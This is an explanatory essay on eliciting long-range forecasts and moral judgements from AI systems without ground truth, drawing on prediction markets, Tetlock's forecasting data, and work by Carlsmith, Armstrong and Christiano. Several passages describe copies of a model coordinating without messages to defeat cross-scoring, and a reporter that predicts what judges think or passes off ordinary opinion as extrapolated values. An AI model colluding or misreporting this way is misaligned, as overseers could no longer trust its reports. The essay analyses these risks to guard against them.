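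A self-resolving market tries to turn scattered evidence into one forecast. In the version that Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed, forecasters report one after another, and each sees all earlier reports. After each report the market closes with some fixed probability. The last forecast, r, then takes the place of the outcome. A forecaster who moved the estimate from q′ to q receives

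r ln(q/q′) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q′)).

If the previous estimate was 5% and the forecaster with unusual evidence raises it to 20%, she gains about 0.11 if the final forecast is 18% and loses about 0.09 if it is 5%. She can therefore profit from an unpopular view, as long as later forecasters take her report as a sign that she has evidence. The last few forecasters get a fixed fee, since they might otherwise gain by misleading the final forecaster. If everyone repeats the same number, the estimate doesn't move, so nobody earns a reward for changing it.

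Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. They assume that forecasters are fully rational, share the same starting beliefs, and have pieces of evidence that are independent once the true answer is fixed. These assumptions are strong for forecasts about the next century, where people disagree about how the world works and often rely on the same few arguments.

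There is little evidence for self-resolving markets. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an ordinary prediction market on whether scientific results would replicate, which got 75% of the outcomes right. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices instead. The market's accuracy is weak evidence for self-resolution, because the traders had expected payment based on the outcomes. If they had known that only the final price would count, nothing but each other's expectations would have supported the price.

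### Checking forecasts against each other

A model's forecasts can be checked for logical consistency without knowing the outcomes or consulting other people. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) lists conditions that a set of probabilities must meet. The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to one. Two wordings of the same question must get the same probability. An event can't be more likely than another event it implies, so a model that gives a 30% chance of nuclear war before 2050 must give at least a 30% chance of it before 2100. For any two events, the sum of their individual probabilities must equal the probability that both happen plus the probability that at least one happens.

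Fixing an inconsistency can improve a forecast without anyone knowing the outcome. Suppose a model gives 70% to "Nuclear war before 2100" and 50% to "No nuclear war before 2100". Changing these to 60% and 40% slightly reduces the sum of the two Brier scores, from 0.34 to 0.32 if there is a war and from 0.74 to 0.72 if there isn't. But a model that gives 99% to nuclear war and 1% to its absence is just as consistent as a model that gives the reverse. As with contrast-consistent search, consistency doesn't show which of the two is more accurate.

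Distant forecasts also involve a kind of consistency over time that people often get wrong. If an event has a probability f in each period, independently of other periods, its probability over T periods is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ.

If the annual chance of nuclear war stays constant at 1%, the chance over a century is 63.4%. Averaging the annual risks would give 1%, and adding them would give 100%. A forecaster whose answers don't fit this calculation may have a good reason, since the risk may not stay constant. In the forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues studied, people's 10- and 25-year answers differed by an average of 0.08 from what their own 5-year answers implied. Specialists in nuclear proliferation were the most consistent, which would support the idea that consistent forecasters are also accurate, but the link between expertise and consistency wasn't statistically significant in a regression.

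### How people did over 25 years

Few researchers have scored precise forecasts over decades. Tetlock and colleagues could do so because Tetlock had put some long-range questions to 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, as part of his research on expert judgement. The forecasters estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare that it had nuclear weapons and back the claim with a test within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about secessions and border changes. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a fair chance of being accurate.

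The table gives average Brier scores. For comparison, the third column gives the score from always predicting the share of cases that changed, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject and horizon | Share that changed | Always predicting that share | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
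| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Proliferation specialists were clearly better than other educated forecasters. Over 25 years, they assigned an average probability of 72% to cases where a country did declare itself a nuclear power and 9% to the others, while non-specialists assigned 52% and 13%. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the conditions for building a bomb are better established scientifically than the conditions for changing a border.

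*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* also reports the chance that the same forecasts ranked a randomly chosen case that happened above a randomly chosen case that didn't. For 25-year proliferation forecasts, this chance was 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for generalists. These figures are so high that the questions may have been easy, the forecasters unusually gifted, or both.

Disputes about what had happened made little difference to the scores. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but didn't openly test nuclear weapons until 1998. Treating it as a declared nuclear power in the first five years left the 5-year scores the same to two decimal places. Counting a disputed change to the border between China and India raised the 25-year border scores from 0.15 to 0.17. Over this period, the words in the questions still applied well enough to score the forecasts meaningfully.

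The sample is a bigger concern. The five positive cases at 25 years involve only three countries, because the researchers counted Pakistan and North Korea in both surveys and India in one. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and answered in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and present the results as a reason to do better studies.

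### AI forecasters

Language models have improved at forecasting events much nearer in time. In a Metaculus tournament from July to October 2023, GPT-4 was significantly less accurate than the median of the human crowd, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of answering 50% every time. Reinforcement learning on forecasting questions later made a model with 8 billion parameters competitive with much larger commercial models at predicting events from May to August 2025. The training also made the model's long-term predictions much more consistent with each other. This may be a sign of better long-term judgement, but a model can learn to give consistent probabilities without learning anything more about the distant future.

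No language model is old enough to have a 25-year forecasting record. Developers could try to create one by training a model only on texts from before 1990 and asking it about the years up to 2015. They would have to keep out later knowledge, which could enter through a misdated document, a modern introduction to an old book, or their own choice of questions. Even if they succeeded, the test would cover only one period of history, though it could include thousands of questions, while Tetlock's forecasters had time for dozens.

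Developers could also use models to judge each other, as in reciprocal scoring or a self-resolving market. This could fail because the models have learned from the same texts. Suppose ten models give a probability of 5% because they were trained on the same mistaken articles, and an eleventh corrects for the mistake and gives 20%. Under reciprocal scoring, the ten receive no penalty and the eleventh receives a penalty of 0.0225. A self-resolving market may not help either, since the proof by Srinivasan and colleagues requires independent evidence, and ten copies of a model provide little more evidence than one.

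Copies of a model can also coordinate without exchanging messages, because each can predict the other's answer by working out its own. Keeping the teams anonymous, which Karger and colleagues proposed in case a forecaster found a friend on the other team, would not prevent this. The lazy agreement between Anna, Bob and Charlie is then easy to reach. Karger and colleagues ruled it out by assuming that the others know one forecaster always does the work in good faith. A developer who had an AI known to be that reliable would have little need to elicit the truth from the others.

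Comparing models may still be useful when they differ in their training data, their methods or the documents they can read. If such models disagree about a distant event, at least one of them is wrong, and people can ask for the reasons. Agreement is harder to interpret, because the forecasts alone don't show how much of it comes from separate evidence.

### From months to decades

Tetlock and colleagues use "Meliorists" for people who expect some forecasting skill to last and "Skeptics" for people who think long-range forecasting is futile. Meliorists can point out that the proliferation specialists, who were more accurate over five years, were also more accurate over 25. Someone who gave a forecaster's early record no weight would have to be certain that something will break every connection between the near and the distant future. Tetlock and colleagues also fitted curves to the growth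 in error between 5 and 25 years and extended them. On these curves, proliferation forecasters would still do better than a constant forecast of 50% after a century, while border forecasters would stop doing better than it soon after 50 years.

This projection is based on only three time horizons, and always forecasting 50% is an easy baseline to beat when events are rare. Over 25 years, a forecaster who gave every country a 0% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons would have scored 0.12, much better than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. Skeptics can add that the researchers chose slow-moving subjects during a fairly calm period, and that expertise made no difference on the harder questions, which were about borders.

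The forecasts of nuclear war are the best evidence for caution. Proliferation specialists put the risk at 5% over 10 years and 11% over 25, compared with 13% and 18% for the other forecasters. No such war happened, so the specialists scored better. However, their forecasts for 50 and 100 years were 29% and 40%, close to the others' 30% and 42%, so knowing which group has scored better so far doesn't help anyone choose between the long-range estimates. Nobody knows how close the world came to such a war, and if one had broken out before 2007, the specialists' average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

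Forecasting records that cover only months include almost no rare, extreme events. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, explain that the tournaments that made superforecasters famous asked about events that would be settled quickly and that the organisers expected to have probabilities between 10% and 90%. The winning forecasters' Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of their competitors. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers add that nobody had tested whether selecting and training forecasters in the same way would help with rare, extreme events, and that any benefit may shrink towards zero as events become rarer.

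An AI's record of predicting events months ahead gives some reason to trust its predictions decades ahead when the same slow causes operate throughout, such as the growth of a population whose future parents are already alive. It gives much less reason when the answer depends on a rare shock or on technology that nobody has built. The record is weaker evidence of honesty than of knowledge. Where news reports are accurate, a model that had learned to predict the reports, much as a human simulator predicts judges, would score as well as one that predicted the events themselves.

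## Moral questions that need unfamiliar concepts

Someone with a perfect forecast of the next three centuries would still have to decide which future she preferred. The standard way to compare plans is to multiply the probability of each possible future by its value and add up the results:

value of plan a = Σ P(w | a) · V(w).

Here P(w | a) is the probability of future w if people carry out plan a, and V(w) is how good w would be. The predictor estimates P, and a narrow reporter can honestly describe much of w. But answering "How good are the consequences of this plan?" requires the whole sum, which nobody can calculate without V.

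The question lies outside narrow elicitation because two people who agreed about every w could still have different Vs. A reporter that answered "very good" would have to get V from somewhere, perhaps the most common opinions in its training data, and the questioner might never find out where.

### Three obstacles

Christiano and colleagues recognised two obstacles to judging a distant future: some facts about it cannot be explained to people, and people lack some of the concepts they would need. A third obstacle is that people may not have settled what to value. Each obstacle takes a different kind of work to overcome.

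Some facts can't be expressed in terms people already know, but a model may still represent them and use them in its forecasts. People who blamed flu on bad air, for example, had no concept of a virus, though someone who understood viruses could have taught them, given enough time. The main task with such facts is therefore to teach people the concepts they lack.

In other cases, nobody has the concept yet. In 1600, no one could have explained expected value to a gambler, because no one had thought of it. Questioning a model doesn't help if the model hasn't formed the concept either, so somebody has to invent it first.

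Standards of value can also be unsettled even when everyone has the relevant facts and concepts. Two members of a hospital committee may agree on how many pigs an experiment will use, how much it will hurt them and how many patients it will probably save, and still disagree about whether to allow it. They weigh the harm to the pigs against the benefit to patients differently, and they couldn't learn which weighting is right from a longer report.

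In the formula, people judge w from a description, which leaves out any fact they have no terms for. If a concept is missing, nobody has a V that applies to w. If standards are unsettled, people have several Vs, which may rank the plans differently.

Conitzer illustrates the danger of limited concepts with a parable in which humans serve ants. The humans do what the ants would want given the ants' own concepts, such as building bridges and helping with defence, and this work keeps the humans from doing science. Presumably no ant could have asked for science or noticed that it was missing. Conitzer worries that human concepts may likewise be too limited to give an advanced AI any useful guidance.

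### An alien form of life

Christiano and colleagues don't describe the alien form of life in their example, so here is a hypothetical one. Several thousand mats of mineral threads live on the seabed of a distant moon. Each mat is a few kilometres wide, feeds on hot springs and repairs its own injuries. Electrical pulses take weeks to cross it. A plan would warm the ocean to make homes for ten million people, and the warming would destroy 4,000 mats.

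| Question | What a narrow reporter could answer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How many mats will the plan destroy? | About 4,000 | Nothing |
| Do the mats pull back from heat, and do they do so sooner if heat has damaged them before? | Yes to both | Nothing |
| Were the mats there before any AI reached the moon? | Yes | Nothing |
| What do the slow pulses do? | They change how the mat grows, and they do other things that people wouldn't understand | Terms for a fact |
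| Does the warming harm a mat in a way that matters to the mat? | It breaks threads, and the mat pulls back | Perhaps a concept |
| Are homes for ten million people worth the loss of 4,000 mats? | None | A settled standard |

The answer about the pulses is honest but doesn't help someone who suspects the pulses are the mat's thoughts. The predictor may track them with variables that match nothing in biology or psychology. If people spent years learning to think in those variables, they might conclude that the pulses resemble a memory, a conversation, or neither.

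The question about harm could turn out to be narrow. If the mats plainly have unpleasant feelings, the model should report them, using the word people already have. The question is harder if the mats have some state that matters to them but is neither a feeling nor a wish. People's ideas about harm come mostly from creatures that feel and want things, so they may not determine whether ending such a state would be a harm. Even a model that predicts the mats well may have no better concept.

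Even if people came to understand the pulses and agreed on a new concept of harm, they would still have to weigh the mats against the homes. The plan provides homes for 2,500 people for each mat it destroys, so people should accept it only if they think those homes matter more than a mat. A narrow reporter can make the disagreement more precise by supplying both numbers, but it can't establish how much a mat matters.

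People may also misidentify the obstacle. Two people who argue about the weight of a mat may think they have different values, when they would agree if they had a concept that both of them lack. Or they may wait for a new concept when they already have everything they need and only have to decide.

### A mind that people can copy and merge

Stuart Armstrong studies how AI systems could extend human values to new situations. His *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026) lists several entities that would blur current moral categories, including uploads (human minds running on computers), imperfect uploads and hive-minds.

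Suppose a company makes a thousand identical copies of an uploaded woman. Each copy does the same hour of distressing work, and the company then merges them into one mind that remembers the hour. We could learn from a narrow reporter how many copies there were, whether they asked to stop, and whether anyone edited the memory afterwards.

It might be unable to explain what happens halfway through the merger, when the copies share some of their thoughts, because people have no terms for such a process. A good answer to how many people exist at that moment may need a concept of a person that nobody has formed. Finally, people have no settled standard for counting identical experiences. Given the same facts about the copies, the plan causes a thousand hours of distress if each copy counts separately, but one hour if identical experiences count only once.

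### What a fully informed person would want

Whether a model could give the right answer about the mats depends on what would make an answer right. One influential approach starts with a person's own good. Norlin (1995) describes it as the view that what is good for her is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood her situation and the different lives open to her, in imagination as well as intellectually. The argument for it goes roughly as follows:

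1. What is good for a person must have some connection with what she cares about.
2. What she wants now may not be good for her, because she may be misinformed.
3. Full information would correct such mistakes.
4. So what is good for her is what she would want for herself if she were fully informed.

*Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995) supports the first premise by asking why anyone would take an interest in her own good if it need not be connected to her motivations. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) supports the second with the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail.

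Sobel himself argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the full-information view is unworkable. One of his reasons, which Murphy (1999) quotes, is that the limitations this view removes play a basic part in shaping how people can value things. For example, a monk who has known only one way of life might be wholly devoted to it. If he gained a vivid understanding of ten thousand other lives, he might no longer be able to feel that devotion, and so might misjudge how good his life had been. He could regain that devotion by forgetting the other lives, but then he couldn't compare them with his own. This is a serious problem for the third premise, because information that corrects some mistakes may also remove the ability to appreciate certain goods.

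Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts that the informed self has any authority over the actual person. According to Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati argues that the full-information account identifies a person with her current motivations, but that these may conflict with her ideals about what kind of person to be. An ambitious woman who wishes she were less ambitious has little reason to obey an informed version of herself who is just as ambitious. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are also part of her motivations. This helps if she clearly wants the ideal to prevail, but it doesn't explain what to do if she is divided about that as well.

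In Peter Railton's version, the question is what the informed self would want the actual, uninformed person to want. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that the answer depends on what the informed self could reliably convey to that person, because the informed self can't want her to have a desire that would be irrational for her. If the mats matter because of something people have no terms for, an informed self may be unable to give them a good reason to care. The difficulty of explaining such facts would then affect what the right answer is, as well as how well a reporter could convey it.

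These accounts concern what is good for a person, so they don't directly address whether a mat matters. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) discusses a wider view, which Carlsmith calls idealising subjectivism. It holds that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would have certain attitudes towards it after some ideal process of reflection. The mats are then valuable relative to people who would come to value them after such reflection.

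Another approach is to ask what the mats would want for themselves if they were fully informed. Carlsmith asks the same about an ant. An ant that understood everything would be more like a god than an ant, and it is unclear why its wishes should determine what is good for ordinary ants. He then asks whether this problem also applies to humans, since a fully informed person would also have to be a very alien creature.

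### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004 as a goal for a powerful AI. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would act on these wishes where they agree. The proposal relies on four assumptions:

1. People's present wishes rest partly on ignorance and poor reasoning, so an AI shouldn't simply carry them out.
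2. There is a way to improve those wishes that people would accept as an improvement.
3. The improved wishes of different people would agree on enough to guide action.
4. An AI could predict these wishes before anyone had gone through the improvement.

Few people would dispute the first, but the second is harder to defend because people disagree about how to reflect as well as about what to value. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting procedure to settle the matter by voting, using the best procedure. The proposal leaves the choice to people's own wishes about who to become, but those wishes may conflict too.

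People might not agree about the mats in the way the third assumption requires. Suppose that after reflecting, 60% of people would want to protect them and 40% would want the homes. An AI that acts only on shared wishes would leave the ocean alone, which isn't neutral because it gives the 60% what they wanted. The proposal extrapolates the wishes of humanity, so it would protect the mats only if people came to care about them. Whether the mats' own interests should count directly is part of what was in dispute.

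The fourth assumption is a hard case of broad elicitation. Developers have examples of what people want now, but none of what they would want after centuries of growing wiser. A model could learn to predict ordinary opinion and output it as extrapolated volition, and nobody could show the error because there would be no examples of extrapolated volition to compare it with.

The online discussion *Against Utilitarianism* considers what Sobel's attack on full information means for Yudkowsky's proposal. The monk's problem seems to apply here, since people who knew far more might lose the ability to appreciate some things they value now. But someone could support the proposal because she thinks extrapolated wishes are a better guide to what is good than present wishes, without believing that they define it. In that case, an occasional loss of this kind wouldn't refute the proposal.

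### Extending concepts from familiar cases

Armstrong's approach is less idealised. A person's goals refer to the features she uses to model the world, such as money, lives and happiness, rather than to the underlying physical reality. When a better model replaces hers, those features may split or disappear, and her goals may no longer be well defined. He calls this "model splintering".

If someone orders a litre of gas and chemists then distinguish nitrogen from oxygen, her order no longer determines what she should get. The same happens with values. At various times people have treated honour as a single thing that included integrity, reputation, rank and chastity. Someone who promised to defend her family's honour would now have to ask which of these she had promised to defend.

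Concept extrapolation means extending a concept sensibly after such a change. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, gives two examples: extending the concept of mass to special relativity, and deciding whether an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog. Applied to morality, the approach assumes that people can tell, without a formal definition, that some extensions of their values are better than others, and that an AI could learn to do this at least as well.

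When a person burns her hand, she suffers damage, pulls the hand away, has an unpleasant feeling and wants it to stop. People call all of this pain and rarely need to ask which part is bad. The mats have the damage and the pulling away, but perhaps not the feeling or the wish for it to stop. Someone who concludes that the feeling is what makes pain bad can then ask whether the mats have feelings. Thinking about the concept of pain may therefore turn part of a broad question into one that a narrow reporter could answer.

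Another person may conclude that pain is bad because it goes against what a creature wants, so she would check the mats for wishes instead of feelings. Both extensions are consistent with everything people have said about burned hands. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* accepts that there may be no single best way to extend an idea such as informed human feedback, but argues that many ways are terrible and some are clearly better than others. The same may be true of pain, since an extension that protected the mats only if they screamed would be a poor one.

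*Value generalisation 2*, another of Armstrong's posts, contrasts values with theories about the physical world. An AI can compare a physical theory with observations and drop any concept that doesn't help, including "human". People wouldn't want it to drop "human" from its values for that reason, and no observation shows which new concept should take its place when those values are extended. In a further post, Armstrong argues that unlimited observation and computation would eventually solve the empirical problem, but that extending values would still require moral choices.

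In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Carlsmith suggests that unusual cases sometimes don't matter much. If someone who values life comes across a pattern in a computer simulation that copies itself, she may be unable to say whether it is alive. But the features that make this unclear may also leave the pattern with little of what she valued in living things. This argument is plausible for the pattern but much less reassuring for the mats. The only reason they are a borderline case of a creature that can suffer may be that people formed their idea of suffering from animals like themselves.

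### When reflection gives several answers

In a 2021 essay, Carlsmith explains why ideal reflection might not produce a single answer. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny machines in intricate patterns. It can't explain the appeal, except to say that it is a bit like happiness, and it thinks the closest short answer to whether the machines are conscious is "no". It warns him that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The example leaves open whether the being has understood something that matters to him or has just become a different creature with different tastes.

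People would be in a similar position if an AI told them that the mats were more valuable than all human life, for reasons no human could follow. Even if the AI were completely honest about its conclusion, they would still need to know why that conclusion should matter to them.

Carlsmith argues that idealising subjectivism has trouble answering this because it recognises no independent truth about value by which to judge a process of reflection. He considers three other ways to choose the process:

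1. It could be whatever gives a person full information. But her final values might depend on the order in which she learned things, as in the dispute about path-dependent judgement, and knowing every fact doesn't tell her how to resolve a conflict between two things she values for their own sake.
2. It could be the process she currently favours. But she may be undecided about that, or she may favour a process that locks in her mistakes.
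3. It could be the process she would favour after ideal reflection. But this is circular, and a process that brainwashed her could also make her approve of brainwashing.

He gives the example of an altruist who learns that a certain novel would turn her into an egoist. The novel contains no falsehoods or plain errors of logic. She now thinks reading it would corrupt her, but after reading it she would think it had opened her eyes. Whether ideal reflection includes reading the novel seems to depend on which of these views she already accepts.

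Carlsmith grants that different processes of reflection may still reach the same conclusions eventually, and that limited agreement could be enough for many purposes. Few of the people he might become would devote the world to eating bricks. Similarly, almost every reasonable way of reflecting might lead people to condemn destroying the mats to make kitchen counters. People could then rely on that answer even if the processes gave different answers about destroying the mats to build homes for ten million people.

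Someone might also argue that people should act as if reflection converges. If it does, they gain by deferring to its conclusions, and if it doesn't, no answer was better than another. A reader of the essay objected that this is a good bet only for people who are still unsure what they value. A person with firm convictions might give up something she considers worth fighting for in exchange for the result of an arbitrary process.

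Carlsmith concludes that people's idealised selves can advise them, but that people still have to choose for themselves, and that some of these choices create their values instead of discovering them. If he is right, even a perfect reporter might not be able to answer "How much does a mat matter?", because the question may have no answer until people have made such choices.

### If there is a moral fact to discover

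Moral realists would say that people have to find out the value of a mat. Kirwin (2023), in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, contrasts views on which a person's reasons depend on her desires with the realist idea that value has an independent source in the world. If there is such a source, the members of the hospital committee can't both be right about the pigs. Their standards are unsettled only in the sense that at least one of them doesn't know the correct standard.

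Realism also changes the role of an ideal judge. A passage quoted in *Against Utilitarianism* distinguishes responses that track an independent fact from responses that make something a fact. For example, an ideal judge of the time is someone whose judgement matches the actual time, so people can choose between judges by looking at a clock. A realist can likewise define an ideal moral judge as someone whose judgements match the moral facts. On this view, some kinds of reflection are less reliable than others, but they don't make different things true.

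Even if moral realism is true, people can learn about the mats from an AI only if some method of inquiry can discover moral facts and they can recognise when an AI is using it. But people have no moral equivalent of a clock to check the AI against. The evidence may look much the same whether or not the moral fact exists, as with the claim that torture is wrong in Bengio and colleagues' design.

A realist can answer that mathematicians discover facts without observing them. This is a good reply to the claim that knowledge always requires an instrument, but it helps less with training a reporter. Mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof, while moral philosophers often disagree about which intuitions to trust and how much weight to give them. If realism is true, a model might know how much a mat matters, but its questioners might still be unable to tell that knowledge from a confident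 guess.

### Teaching an AI to reason as people would

Carlsmith's 2026 essay starts from the fact that advanced AI systems will have to extend human concepts to situations that people haven't encountered and may not understand. Philosophers do something similar when they seek reflective equilibrium, revising both general principles and their intuitions about particular cases until the two fit together. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, wants AIs to extend human concepts in ways that humans would endorse on reflection.

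He calls this "human-like" rather than "correct" philosophy because there may be no objectively correct way to do some of it. If so, teaching an AI ethics may be more like raising it in a culture than like teaching it physics. He accepts that humans may differ in how they would extend their values, so developers also have to ask whose philosophy they mean.

Carlsmith distinguishes being able to reason in this way from being disposed to. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the ability, since a superintelligence would know very well how humans would extend their ethics. The main challenge is getting it to use that knowledge in its own reasoning.

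This changes the problem with a human simulator. In the SmartVault, a reporter that predicted a judge's opinion was useless because the diamond's location didn't depend on what the judge thought. If the value of a mat depends on what people would think after good reflection, a model that correctly predicts those views gives the right answer. But its training examples come from people who haven't finished reflecting, so it may learn to predict what they think now. And if realists are right, even a perfect prediction of what people would conclude could be mistaken.

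Carlsmith doesn't think developers must solve all of ethics in advance. Many philosophical mistakes do limited damage, and an AI that is unsure can often ask people. He is more worried about mistakes that become permanent, and gives early decisions about space colonisation as a possible example. The plan to warm the ocean would be a permanent mistake, since nobody could restore the mats after deciding that they had mattered.

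One reader of *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* thought the essay understated the difficulty. In the reader's view, AIs might become better than people at most things while remaining bad at philosophy, and by then it might be too late to stop. The reader saw a small chance of recovering if the AIs realised how bad they were at philosophy and what that implied, but expected them to lack that kind of judgement too.

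### What tests of moral judgement measure

People can't grade moral judgement the way they grade forecasts. Carlsmith points out that someone evaluating long-range forecasting can at least score shorter-range forecasts, or old ones. In ethics, even easy cases have no outcome that would show who was right.

Researchers often use majority opinion instead, as Wen and colleagues did, so their tests measure how well a model predicts opinion. Suppose 55 of 100 people would protect the mats and 45 would not. A model that answers "protect" would be correct by this standard. If six of the 55 changed their minds, the same answer would be wrong, although nothing about the mats had changed. Using moral philosophers as judges would have the same limitation, even if their opinions were better informed.

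Armstrong's *Value generalisation 2* divides human judgement into three steps, which suggest tests that depend less on the final verdict. People first notice that a situation doesn't fit their usual categories, then choose the concepts that matter in it, and then weigh those concepts to reach a verdict. Armstrong thinks language models are good at the weighing but can go wrong if someone gives them a misleading description.

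Armstrong tried this on Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model released in 2026, with a variation on an old story. Plato supposedly defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes responded by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong described the chicken only as a small, pale fellow whom Diogenes considered too stupid to be human. The model concluded that the fellow was clearly human. It noticed the resemblance to the story and suggested using a chicken instead, but didn't raise the possibility that the fellow was one.

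This was a single informal prompt, so it is little evidence of how often models make such mistakes. It was also a hard test. Armstrong admits that people given only that description would probably have drawn the same conclusion, and a reader objected that the people in the story could see the chicken while the model had only a few words. Still, the exchange shows that the model's moral reasoning was sound given the description but that it failed to question the description, which a test of verdicts would miss.

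Developers could measure this more systematically by describing each case in several ways. Suppose a model recommends protection in 80 of 100 cases when the descriptions call the beings "creatures", but in only 30 when they call them "mineral growths". At least 50 of its verdicts changed with the wording, which is a fault if the facts were the same, whichever verdicts are right. But a model that always recommended destruction would pass this test, so passing isn't evidence that a model's verdicts are good.

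| Test | What a high score shows when no agreed answer exists |
|---|---|
| The model's verdicts match those of most people | It can predict common opinion |
| Its verdicts match those of moral philosophers | It can predict expert opinion |
| Its verdicts stay the same when the wording changes | It isn't easily swayed by descriptions |
| It asks for facts that a description leaves out | It notices when it knows too little to judge |
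| It says that existing concepts don't settle a case | It can recognise some broad questions, if it doesn't say this about everything |

Rewarding a model for admitting that a question is unsettled is harder than it looks, as Canavan and colleagues found with political claims. People would first need to agree on which questions are unsettled, and moral realists and their opponents would give different lists.

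Carlsmith also suggests letting AIs reflect on their ethical views in a safely contained setting and studying the conclusions they reach. Developers could compare runs that begin with different books or different questions. If most runs ended in the same view of the mats, that view would not depend on which book or question came first. As with forecasts, though, agreement between copies of one model would be weak evidence that people would reach the same view, or that the view is correct.

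Another possible test is to train a model only on texts written before 1700 and see whether it comes to condemn slavery when it reflects. If it did, it would have anticipated a great change in moral opinion and reached what most people today think is the right answer. But as Carlsmith notes, observing where a consensus forms is different from showing that the consensus is right. The people marking this test would rely on their own conviction that slavery is wrong, and they have no such conviction about the mats.

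## Leaving the evaluation to future people

Nobody today has to know how much a mat matters if somebody wiser can work it out before it is too late. Christiano and colleagues use this idea to argue that narrow answers may be enough, even for choosing between plans whose effects last for centuries. Their argument has roughly four premises:

1. AI systems can keep people safe while gaining resources for them and keeping their options open.
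2. People can judge whether they are safe in terms they already understand.
3. People who are safe and have time become wiser.
4. Wiser people can answer the hard questions about what is good.

If the premises hold, people today can ask only narrow questions, such as whether they will have food tomorrow and whether the woman on camera is the one who was there yesterday, and leave the decision about the mats to later people. Christiano and colleagues also describe how an AI could choose actions on this basis, to illustrate why narrow elicitation may suffice. They don't claim that the procedure is precise or even necessarily desirable.

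### How the delegation works

A delegate is a person to whom somebody hands on an evaluation. By default it is a near-future version of oneself, because people tend to trust someone so similar. A person who is about to die, or who thinks a friend would decide more wisely, can choose somebody else. In a world without chance, the procedure has five steps:

1. The AI predicts what would happen to a person over the next 24 hours under each action it is considering. She questions it about these predictions and decides how much she likes what happened to each version of herself. If one version got dinner and the other missed a meal, she will probably prefer the first. She doesn't try to work out any long-run effects.
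2. From all the people in all these possible worlds, she picks the one whose decisions she most trusts. This is the first delegate.
3. The first delegate picks a second delegate from the same set of worlds. The first delegate doesn't exist yet, so the AI has to predict her choice.
4. The process repeats many times. If it goes well, the delegates get wiser and gradually form opinions about the distant future.
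5. The AI predicts how much the last delegate would like each of the actions available today, and takes the one she would like best.

Honest narrow answers matter at every step, because a delegate who looks well on camera might be an actor or a double. AIs could help people with the questioning, for example by having two AIs debate which of two people would make the better delegate and support their claims with answers elicited from the predictor.

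Suppose Nora's AI can either start warming the distant moon's ocean now or wait and keep the equipment ready. Nora has no idea whether the mats matter.

| Who chooses | Options the AI predicts | Choice and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nora today | Herself tomorrow if the warming starts, kept awake by the pumps; herself tomorrow if the AI waits, well rested | The rested Nora, who will think more clearly |
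| First delegate: Nora tomorrow | Herself in ten years after studying the mats; herself in ten years after doing other work | The Nora who studied the mats |
| Second delegate: Nora in ten years | Herself ten years later; Ines, a biologist who has spent thirty years learning to interpret the pulses | Ines, who understands the mats better |
| Third delegate: Ines | Her verdict on the two actions | Warming at once: 0 out of 10. Waiting: 9 out of 10 |

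The AI therefore waits. Nora made her first choice only because she wanted to be rested, so Ines is the first person to judge the mats. If Ines had instead found that the pulses were ordinary chemistry, she might have scored immediate warming 9 and waiting 8, because waiting had delayed the homes. The AI would then have started the pumps, even though every delegate came from a world in which the AI waited.

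The example uses a few large jumps to keep the chain short. With a new delegate every day, a ten-year chain would have about 3,650 steps.

### Chance, imagined worlds and regret

The real world isn't deterministic, so Nora can only choose between probability distributions over the people she might be tomorrow. Each later distribution should then be the one with the highest expected score, as judged by a random member of the distribution before it.

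Suppose there is a 60% chance that tomorrow's events leave Nora curious about the mats, and a 40% chance that they leave her longing to go back to Earth. The curious Nora gives ten years of study a score of 6 and a job on Earth a score of 5. The homesick Nora gives them 0 and 10. The job has the higher average score, 7 against 3.6 for study, but a vote among the possible Noras, weighted by probability, would favour study. It isn't obvious which method is right, or whether a 10 from one Nora means as much as a 10 from the other. Christiano and colleagues accept that questions about combining judgements are not straightforward, but believe people can resolve them.

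The procedure also relies on answers about worlds that will never exist. The AI has to say how Nora would answer a question next week if the AI took one action now and another later, including actions it will end up rejecting. Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether it is reasonable to require this. They think it is plausible only because any system that plans far ahead already has to consider such possibilities, at least implicitly.

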